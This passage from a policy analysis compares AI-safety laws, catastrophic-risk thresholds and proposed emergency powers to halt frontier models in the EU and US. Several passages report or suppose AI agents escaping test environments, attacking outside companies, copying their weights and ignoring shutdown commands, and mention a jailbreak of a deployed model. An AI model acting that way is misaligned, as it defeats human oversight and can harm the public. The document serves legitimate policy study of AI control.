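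Gardhouse and colleagues accept that letting companies choose their methods may help the rules keep up. A fixed test written into the Code in July 2025 would probably have been far too easy for the models of late 2026. This flexibility only works if the AI Office has people who can recognise a bad choice, so staffing is the more important problem.

The AI Office reportedly had 125 employees in late 2025, against a target of 140, and their work ranged from robotics to socially useful AI. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, employs about 30 people and concentrates almost entirely on agent risks. Gardhouse and colleagues put basic pay for senior technical staff at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000. The UK's AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000, and AI companies' European offices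 pay several times the Commission's rates. It is also unclear where the AI Office would get the computing power for its own evaluations, while the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

Those staffing figures date from before enforcement began, and the Commission has since added outside expertise. In response to doubts about the Act, Virkkunen says the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control and draws on a scientific panel of 60 experts. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models. The Commission has sought bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract for evaluating agents.

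Outside experts can run tests for the AI Office, but its own staff still have to read the replies, decide which models to test and defend any fines in court. Virkkunen's remark about learning of incidents from the press makes the criticism harder to dismiss.

### Systemic-risk duties elsewhere

Few other governments have gone as far as the EU. Schwab and colleagues examined the law in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, among them Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. Their data run to 30 July 2026 and exclude the United States and China.

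Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision on assessing large-scale risks from general-purpose AI, but only four have put one into binding law. Brazil's binding rules apply to courts that adopt AI and to people who distribute AI-made campaign material, and Australia's binding rule applies to suppliers of internet services. Only the EU and South Korea place a binding duty on model developers across the whole economy. Korea's law covers "AI business operators", which include companies that only use AI as well as developers. The EU and Korea are also the only two that bring models into scope through a capability threshold or official designation.

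Bills in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria would make assessments compulsory for providers, but none had passed by the end of July. Elsewhere, governments mostly assign assessment to themselves. Public authorities bear 46% of the assessment duties in the study, and none of those duties requires assessment before a model's release. Fewer than a quarter of all the provisions require anyone to share the result with a named authority. In most of these places, a company could lawfully withhold an assessment showing that its model could run a cyber attack alone.

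The comparison somewhat favors the EU, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge, because they built their categories partly from the AI Act. They also recorded only what the laws require, not whether companies comply or authorities enforce the laws, so Korea could have fewer rules but better enforcement.

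## Harm thresholds in US law and what "material risk" means

California, New York and Illinois share one definition of catastrophic risk. It sets minimum figures, which the EU's definition of systemic risk does not. The states' definition developed through a vetoed bill, an act that was later replaced, and several drafts. Congress has enacted nothing similar, though there are federal proposals, including a draft bill from Anthropic.

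### From SB 1047 to the shared definition

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. It would have barred developers from releasing a large model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties, a term the bill did not quantify, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or serious crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight, as well as other grave harms of comparable severity.

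An earlier draft was even stricter. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, the draft defined a "hazardous capability" as a model's ability to enable such a harm in a way that would be significantly more difficult without the model. To certify a model as safe, a developer had to be able to reasonably rule out such a capability, with a margin for error. The definition did not depend on how likely anyone was to use the capability.

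Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In a message quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, drafted SB 53 to implement the group's recommendations.

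The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE bill, was in development at the same time. It kept the ban on releases that pose an "unreasonable risk" but replaced "mass casualties" with 100 deaths or serious injuries and doubled the monetary threshold to $1 billion.

The bill also had a stricter test for harm that a person inflicts with a model's help. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Suppose one user in ten million would try to make a nerve agent with a chatbot's help. Any particular user is very unlikely to try, but among 100 million users about ten would. The bill did not specify whether a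 court should consider the probability for a single user or for all users together.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes "probable consequence" as a general condition of the RAISE bill. In the bill's text, the condition applies only when a person intervenes, so it would not have applied to harm that an agent caused by itself.

New York's governor signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and used California's definition instead. Illinois adopted a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine calls "virtually identical" to the other two.

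| Text | What became of it | Minimum harm | Likelihood | Link to the model | Effect of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties" or at least $500 million | "Unreasonable risk" | "Caused or materially enabled" | No release |
| RAISE Act as first passed, New York | Signed in December 2025, replaced in March 2026 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion | "Unreasonable risk" | "Caused or materially enabled", with a stricter test if a person did the harm | No release |
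| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | Amended before passage | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk" | "Materially contribute" | Duties to assess, disclose and explain |
| SB 53 as enacted | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk" | "Materially contribute" | Duties to assess and disclose |
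| RAISE Act as amended | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Duties to assess and disclose |
| SB 315, Illinois | Applies from 1 January 2027, in stages | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Duties to assess and disclose, with a yearly audit |

### The definition, phrase by phrase

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the statute's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

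Because the definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk," it can apply before anyone is hurt. The statute does not specify who must be able to foresee the harm, but a developer whose own tests revealed a danger could hardly deny that it was foreseeable.

The risk must come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. "Use" includes the developer's own use of an unreleased model, and "storage" would cover a model stolen from the company's servers. The definition is clearer about unreleased models than EU law, where lawyers dispute whether the duties apply before release.

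The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, so the model need not be the only cause.

The harm must also be large enough, with either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion, counting intangible property. The natural reading counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 40 deaths and 15 serious injuries would be enough. The statute does not define serious injury. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage or loss. If an agent destroys $400 million worth of a bank's equipment and the bank's shares lose $5 billion, only the $400 million counts. Without this exclusion, a single failure at a listed company could pass $1 billion through the fall in its share price alone.

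It is less clear whether lost income counts. If a cyberattack closes 300 hospitals for a week, most of the cost might be cancelled operations and unpaid wages, which are not obviously "damage to, or loss of, property".

The $1 billion threshold is also fixed, whereas SB 1047 would have raised its figure every year with inflation. At 3% inflation, $1 billion would be worth about $744 million in today's money in ten years, so the threshold will slowly become easier to reach.

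The harm must arise from "a single incident", a phrase the statute does not define. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision
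- evading the control of its developer or user

The middle item matters most for agents, and it is narrower than it looks. If an extortion gang directs an agent step by step through a hospital network and causes $3 billion of damage, the attack may fall outside the definition because a human supervised the agent throughout. The same attack would fall inside it if the gang had started the agent and left it unsupervised. The statute does not specify whether supervision by a criminal counts as "meaningful", and a court might well decide that it does not. The July 2025 draft avoided the problem because it also covered a model that could "assist in a cyberattack".

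The enacted text also excludes most accidents. Suppose an agent at a water treatment plant misreads a sensor, adds too much chlorine and seriously injures 200 people. It has not built a weapon or attacked a computer. Murder and assault require a guilty state of mind, and the list of crimes does not include manslaughter or criminal negligence. SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill covered crimes based on recklessness or gross negligence, which might have included this accident. Under the enacted text, it would qualify only if the agent had also evaded control, for example by ignoring an operator who tried to stop it.

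The definition excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm done by a model together with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

### Must both the figures and the listed events be met?

The statute's wording makes the definition a single test, but summaries differ. The Future of Privacy Forum lists four alternatives joined by "or": the 50 casualties or $1 billion, the weapons, the unsupervised crimes and the loss of control. Gluck, in a comparison published by the same organisation, presents a single test but then comments that the definition "also" includes behaviours such as evading a developer's control.

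Under the statute, an agent's escape from its test environment presents a catastrophic risk only if it creates a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. If the items were alternatives, a brief escape that harmed nobody would also qualify.

The drafting history supports the statute's wording. In the July 2025 draft, the harm had to come from an incident "involving a dangerous capability", and a separate definition listed those capabilities. By September, legislators had merged that definition into the definition of catastrophic risk, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records, and the list remained a condition.

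The words "arising from a single incident" directly follow the property figure, so a lawyer could argue that they limit only the $1 billion and that any foreseeable risk of 51 deaths is enough. On that reading, murder and assault would be on the list only for the property damage they cause, which can't be what legislators intended.

### The two jobs of "material"

The term "material risk" sets how likely a harm must be. A harm with a 2% chance of happening is not probable, so it would fail a test that required a probable consequence, but it could easily be a material risk. The term also lets the law apply before any harm has occurred.

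The word "materially" in "materially contribute" sets how much the model must contribute to the harm. Suppose a terrorist group has money, a laboratory and a trained chemist, but has failed for a year at one step in making a nerve agent. If a model solves that step, it has contributed materially, even though the group did everything else. If it only translates a manual and saves the chemist an afternoon, it probably hasn't. According to Gluck, New York's amendment dropped both "probable consequence" and "substantial factor", which leaves a broad standard.

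The word "material" does not reduce the amount of harm required in either phrase. If a developer knows there is a 90% chance that its agents will kill 30 people, and no realistic chance that they will kill more than 50 or cause $1 billion in damage, the risk is not catastrophic under the statute.

The deception category of critical safety incident also uses the word, requiring a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, so both the increase and the underlying risk must be material. The statute doesn't specify whether a deception that raises the chance of a disaster from 1% to 1.3% meets this requirement.

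The law sets a higher threshold for protecting whistleblowers. An employee who reports a danger, rather than a breach of the law, needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A risk could therefore be material enough that the company must manage it but not substantial enough to protect an engineer who reports it to the Attorney General.

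### How far the law has moved from high harm to material risk

The harm thresholds have changed little overall and remain high. The casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50 between the summer and autumn of 2025, but the monetary threshold is twice what SB 1047 proposed.

The likelihood test probably became easier to meet when "material" replaced "unreasonable". Whether a risk is unreasonable normally depends on the value of the activity and the cost of making it safer, so a developer could argue that a 1% chance of disaster is reasonable for a model that will speed up cancer research. "Material" does not obviously allow that argument, because it concerns only the risk.

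The consequences of meeting the test became much weaker. SB 1047 and the original RAISE bill would have banned releasing a model that met it. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can conclude that its model poses a catastrophic risk, publish a summary of the assessment and release the model. The July 2025 draft would have required the developer to publish its reasoning for going ahead, but the enacted text does not.

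The Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, misleads the public, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. None of these penalties is for the risk itself, so the framework's wording can matter more than the statute's. A developer that releases a model above a certain risk level breaks the law if its framework promised to withhold such models, but it has much more freedom if it promised only to "consider" withholding them.

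New York cut its fines along with the duties. The original bill allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, while the current limits are $1 million and $3 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the same limits for Illinois.

The states have adopted a material-risk threshold for what developers must assess and disclose, but most incident reports are still required only after harm occurs.

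### Ten incidents of $200 million

Suppose unsupervised agents running on one frontier model break into ten electricity companies between January and October. Each break-in is a cyberattack of the listed kind, destroys $200 million worth of equipment and injures nobody. The damage totals $2 billion, twice the threshold, but if each break-in is a separate incident, none of them comes near $1 billion.

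Earlier texts would have treated the same events differently.

| Text | Which harms count together | When the total would reach the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure | Third break-in ($600 million) |
| RAISE Act as first passed | No requirement of a single incident | Fifth break-in ($1 billion) |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Sixth break-in ($1.2 billion), if a court saw one course of conduct |
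| SB 53 as enacted, and the New York and Illinois laws | A "single incident" | Never, if each break-in is separate |

Legislators removed "scheme, or course of conduct" from the California bill in 2025, which makes it harder to argue that the remaining phrase covers a ten-month campaign.

If the agents attacked all ten companies in the same hour, following one plan, an authority could reasonably call it a single incident. Insurers have long argued over the same question because many policies pay per occurrence, and the answer often depends on whether one counts causes or effects. The ten break-ins might have one cause, such as a flaw in how the developer trained the model, and ten separate effects. SB 53 does not specify which to count.

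This gap matters for agents because ten agents running on one model are much more likely than ten unrelated burglars to repeat the same error.

The break-ins might still matter before a larger attack happens, because the definition concerns risk. After three successful attacks on electricity companies, a developer could foresee an attack on ten at once, which would cost $2 billion in one incident. The developer would then have to deal with that risk under its framework, although it might not have to report any of the break-ins.

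### A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5 billion loss

Suppose a developer's risk team estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that one of its agents, acting without supervision, will attack a clearing bank and cause a $5 billion loss of property. The loss is large enough, it would come from one incident, the team has foreseen it, and unsupervised cyberattacks are on the statute's list. Whether the risk meets the definition then depends on whether a 0.1% yearly chance is material, and the statute gives no number.

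A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could call the risk immaterial because the expected loss is $5 million a year, or 0.025% of revenue. The 99.9% chance that nothing happens also sounds reassuring.

An official could answer that nobody can spread the loss over a thousand years, since the bank's customers would bear all of it at once. The chance of a disaster also rises to about 2% over twenty years, and if ten developers each run the same risk, the chance of at least one disaster in a given year is about 1%.

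In a similar context, US securities law, courts decide whether an uncertain event is material to investors by considering both its probability and its size. On that approach, a 0.1% chance of a $5 billion loss could well be material. But SB 53 already has a separate condition for size, so a developer could argue that "material" refers only to probability, and no court has settled the point.

The threshold isn't a measure of expected loss either.

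| Risk | Expected loss per year | Can it be a catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5 billion loss | $5 million | Yes, if 0.1% is material |
| 1-in-20 chance of a $100 million loss | $5 million | No, too small |
| Certain loss of $900 million | $900 million | No, too small |

A company would have every reason to worry most about the last row, and the statute leaves it out.

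The developer decides first what counts as a material risk. Its framework must describe the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but it may choose those thresholds itself, as under the EU's Code of Practice. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The Attorney General would find it hard to show that calling a 0.1% risk immaterial was unreasonable or in bad faith.

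One reason to leave the number out is that nobody can measure a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 for an event that has never happened. Two competent teams might estimate 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. A fixed limit would shift the argument from the meaning of "material" to the estimate, and would favor the more optimistic team. Lawmakers could avoid some of this by requiring developers to publish the probability they treat as material, which would at least let outsiders compare developers. New York may reach the same result through regulation, since Gluck notes that the RAISE Act gives its regulators direct power to make rules.

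### Is the threshold too high?

Supporters of a high threshold want the law to focus on the worst dangers without burdening everyone else. The California legislature's findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Industry groups pressed for a narrow law. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce and others opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported the bill.

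Two other rules weaken the argument about small companies. The computing threshold already exempts most of them, and the revenue test, which legislators raised from $100 million to $500 million, spares smaller frontier developers the heaviest duties. The harm threshold mainly helps small companies that have trained a frontier model, because they must still report incidents and would have far more to report if the threshold were $1 million. It also helps the largest companies, which need to plan only for disasters.

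Predictability is a better argument for a numeric threshold, since a figure is easier to apply than the EU's word "significant". But a figure makes only the size of the harm predictable, because nobody can yet predict what a court will accept as a material risk.

The threshold also leaves lesser harms to other law. SB 53 adds to the duties under existing law without replacing them, so the ten electricity companies could still sue. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

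The main objection is that the law acts too late. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 quotes the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which says that early measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible". A $1 billion threshold makes this dilemma worse, because the evidence would come from smaller incidents. If officials learn about agent break-ins only when one costs more than $1 billion, they will miss the earlier, smaller ones.

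Because the definition covers future harm, developers must plan for a disaster in their published frameworks before one happens. But an official can hardly judge a framework without knowing how often the company's agents have come close to causing serious harm.

The two kinds of duty could have different thresholds. A high threshold makes sense for costly duties such as a ban on release, where a mistaken decision could destroy a product. It makes much less sense for a short confidential report, which costs a large developer very little. SB 53 uses the same definition for planning and for most of its reporting, even though the bans that would have justified such a high threshold were dropped.

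California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The yearly review need not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds and the single-incident requirement. New York's yearly reports, which begin in 2028, may recommend changes to any part of the act. The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 provides for similar reports from 2029.

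## Emergency powers: who can stop a model, and on what evidence

Under California's SB 53, no state official can order a developer to stop a model, even one that the developer considers a catastrophic risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Four American proposals for a similar power appeared between July and November 2026, but none had become law by early December.

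The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders. The AI Kill Switch Act, also a bipartisan House bill, would leave the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Under Anthropic's AEGIS draft, which the company circulated to a few congressional offices, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. A California state agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that officials be able to halt a model at once and defend the order in court afterwards, according to UA.News.

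| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence | How long the order lasts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination, then a written finding with reasons | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Hearing at the department; a federal court for final orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Includes hiding capabilities, evading shutdown, loss of control, and conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | The Secretary's own determination | No limit reported | None reported |
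| AEGIS draft | Foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A detailed case from Commerce | No limit reported | The court decides before the model stops |
| California's report | Imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of loss of human control | State officials | Compelling evidence | Until the imminent danger has passed | Court challenge while the order is in force |

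### What "imminent" adds

The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word from SB 53, including the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It is slightly broader on weapons, because it includes cyber weapons and covers help from a model even if that help is below expert level, as long as it isn't publicly available. An emergency order also requires the risk to be imminent, which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

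"Material" concerns how likely the harm is, and "imminent" concerns how soon it could happen. If evaluators estimate a 5% chance that a model will help someone carry out an attack of the required size within a year, most people would call that risk material. But if the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance in any one week is only about 0.1%, and an official would struggle to show that an attack was close. The official could show this if the evaluators had found a group already following the model's instructions and buying the ingredients.

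The bill's wording allows a looser reading, because "present" describes the risk rather than the harm, and a 5% yearly chance of harm exists today. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would make every catastrophic risk imminent and the word "imminent" would add nothing.

The stricter reading excludes dangers that build up slowly or start later. A company might announce that it will publicly release a model's weights in four months. The danger would begin on release, and no order could then recall the copies people had downloaded. The Secretary might have to wait until shortly before the release to act, and would have little time if the company brought the date forward.

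It makes sense to limit emergency orders to imminent risks, because they skip the usual procedure, which is hard to justify when there is time to follow it. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists no other power to block a model. If a risk is material but not imminent, the evaluator recommends corrective action and the developer has 14 days to describe its response. The evaluator then gives an opinion on whether that response is adequate, but the developer could keep selling the model even if the opinion is poor.

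The Kill Switch Act's reported triggers don't all depend on a forecast. Officials could act on something a model had done, such as evading a shutdown order, without predicting when it would cause a disaster. The Act's casualty threshold is a fifth of SB 53's, and its threshold for economic damages is a tenth. "Economic damages" could also include a hospital's lost income, which SB 53 may leave out. But the casualty and economic damage triggers apply only after harm has happened, so officials could use them only to prevent more of it.

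### How a FRONTIER order would work

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. She must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. An order can cover all or part of a model's development, release and internal use. For example, she could let a model keep answering questions but bar its developer from running it as an agent on outside networks. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions, such as fine-tuned ones, and later models trained largely on the original's outputs.

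If a developer received a provisional order on 1 March and asked for a hearing the next day, the Secretary would have to decide by 1 April. The provisional order would then lapse on 8 April, unless she replaced it with a final one. If the developer didn't ask for a hearing, the order would lapse on 15 April, after 45 days. She couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

A final order needs a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. One issued on 7 April would expire on 6 July. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding based on current facts each time, and would have to lift it earlier if the danger passed.

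Until there is a final order, a developer can bring only constitutional claims to court. Its other remedy is a hearing within the department, before an officer the Secretary may choose. The Secretary has to show at the hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. In the example, the department would be judging its own decision for 37 days. A developer that lost a month's revenue to a mistaken order would find this hard to accept, but a faster route to court would also let developers delay justified orders.

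The federal district court in Washington can then review the final order, which stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. If evaluators put the chance of an attack at 3% and the developer put it at 0.1%, the judge would ask whether the Secretary had reasonable grounds to believe the evaluators, without deciding which estimate was right.

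Much of the evidence would come from those evaluators, whom the Commerce Department would license. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Only "very large" developers, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must have an evaluator. An emergency order could still stop a smaller developer's model, but the Secretary would have less information about it and would depend more on incident reports. Under this bill, reportable incidents include any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt.

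Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day. Anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

### The suspension of two models in June 2026

The Commerce Department had already stopped two models that summer without any of these procedures, using export controls. These rules govern sending goods, software and technology abroad, and can also cover sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States. On 12 June the department required Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*, which summarises a report by Congress's research service, adds that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according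 to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

The public evidence was thin. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 give information about security weaknesses when they directed it at websites. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* calls this a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning a trick that gets past some of a model's safeguards. It cites a security executive, Katie Moussouris, who thought such information far more useful to defenders than to attackers. It also criticises the government for acting in secret on reports it did not publish.

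*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and that a legal technology firm sued. The department withdrew the controls but kept the right to reconsider. The episode also worried other governments. According to Politico, Reuters reported in July that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology.

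A FRONTIER order would have had to describe the danger, the steps that might remove it and the conditions for lifting the restriction. The Secretary would have had to send it to Congress within three days. The bill also makes its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That rule might not have prevented the June order, though, because the department could have cited foreign access to sensitive technology as its reason instead.

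Export controls are also a poor substitute for an emergency power. They stopped two models quickly because Anthropic had foreign users it could not easily separate from its other users. They would do little about a model that only American employees used inside the company.

Three months later the White House chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, the Associated Press reported. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so it gives officials no power to stop a model.

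### The AEGIS draft and its critics

Anthropic had reason to distrust executive power by the time Politico published the company's AEGIS draft on 16 October. Besides the June order, it was fighting the Defense Department in court over being labeled a supply-chain risk. Under the draft, the Commerce Department couldn't stop a model on its own authority, even if it was sure of the danger. It would have to petition the federal district court in Washington, and no other federal agency could act in its place.

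*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes terms under which the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. In the dispute between the 3% and 0.1% estimates, the judge would have to decide which was right before stopping anything.

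Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a critique of the draft by Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group. By Calvin's account, to stop a model, Commerce would need to show an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage, and explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the harm. The court would have to consider the harm of stopping the model, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm of letting the model run. The draft would also bar states from suspending models themselves. Calvin concluded that passing it would leave people less protected against catastrophe than existing law does.

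His point about the court's instructions is a little too strong, because a judge would consider the developer's losses only after Commerce had shown a danger of that size. But the instructions could still matter when the danger is large but unlikely. A 2% chance of a $5 billion loss in the next month is an expected loss of $100 million. If a suspension cost the developer $400 million in the same month, a judge who compared the two figures could refuse the order. The FRONTIER Act does not tell the Secretary to make that comparison before issuing an emergency order.

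Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics in a statement that appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the threshold came directly from California law, and that it neither absolved companies of liability nor restricted the government's other tools for protecting the public, such as export controls and national security powers. He compared the court procedure to existing powers to deal with urgent chemical and workplace dangers, and said the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. He also accepted that the threshold must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and said it was probably time to reconsider it.

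The AEGIS draft uses a threshold from California's SB 53 to decide when a court may stop a model, whereas SB 53 uses it to decide which risks a developer must plan for and disclose. A figure reached as a compromise for planning and disclosure isn't necessarily right for emergencies. Cimino's point about liability is also limited, because a right to sue for damages helps victims after an attack but doesn't stop the model beforehand. The bar on state suspensions matters for that reason. According to Mowshowitz, eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to prohibit further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. Under the draft, states could keep their liability laws but lose the ability to obtain that kind of order.

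Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with workplace safety because mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He would have the government take a model down first and argue afterwards. He also notes that American workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. Court procedures can therefore be fast if the law allows it.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI was more favourable. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic some credit for proposing it, but found it weaker than FRONTIER in two main ways. The AEGIS draft gives officials almost no power to write detailed rules, while FRONTIER gives them broad power, and the AEGIS shutdown power is also weaker. Bullock pointed out that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit rulemaking and shutdown powers if they didn't trust the executive branch, since these are the powers a president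 could most easily turn against a company he disliked.

He thought the draft better than FRONTIER on auditors' access to information and on employing them continuously. Hashim also praised its provisions on company security and failures of containment, and Cimino pointed out that it would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model. But Bullock objected that auditors under Anthropic's draft would need no government licence, and he expected them to compete by offering laboratories the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If he is right, the 72-hour duty to report an imminent risk would rest on evaluators with a commercial reason not to find one.

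On 20 October, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had promised changes to the bill. On 5 November, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, still described the bill as an early, private draft.

### California's separate trigger for loss of control

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to build a kill switch. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he reopened the question in September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside companies. The Government Operations Agency's recommendations, published on 16 November, include requiring large developers to show that they can shut down their models, according to CalMatters.

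Under California's report, state officials could halt a model on compelling evidence of either an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. A serious risk of losing control is enough by itself in the report, whereas SB 53 and FRONTIER count loss of control as a catastrophic risk only if it might cause more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage.

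The difference would matter if an agent copied its model's weights to a rented server and began ignoring its developer's commands, but had not yet damaged anything. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary would have to find that the agent now threatened a disaster of the required size, which would mean guessing what it would do next. Under California's proposal, an official could act because the developer was losing control, whatever the agent was likely to do. That makes sense, because once the developer has lost control completely, ordering it to shut the agent down may achieve nothing.

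Legislators would have to define loss of control carefully. An agent that spreads across a hundred servers has escaped control, but so has one that briefly keeps working to finish a task after somebody presses stop. If the definition covered both, officials could halt a model over an ordinary software fault. The words "serious risk" should exclude such a fault, but companies would want the law to exclude it explicitly.

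The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, such as cutting an agent's internet access instead of halting the whole model. They would have to withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate each case and update its safety guidance.

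Accounts differ on whether the company must first refuse to act. CalMatters says the power applies when developers refuse to contain a system, while UA.News lists no such condition. If refusal is required, officials would lose time asking, and a company could delay an order by promising a repair. If it isn't, the state could stop a model whose developer was already dealing with the problem, although the rule on least restrictive measures should discourage that.

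According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the report would also give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The cap would be a standing limit on development and wouldn't require an emergency.

*What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of supportive comments, includes one from Bullock, who writes that he had expected the kill switch section to be "kind of silly" but found it useful. In the same collection, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promises to work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". The recommendations are not binding until the legislature passes them.

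### Whether federal law should override the states

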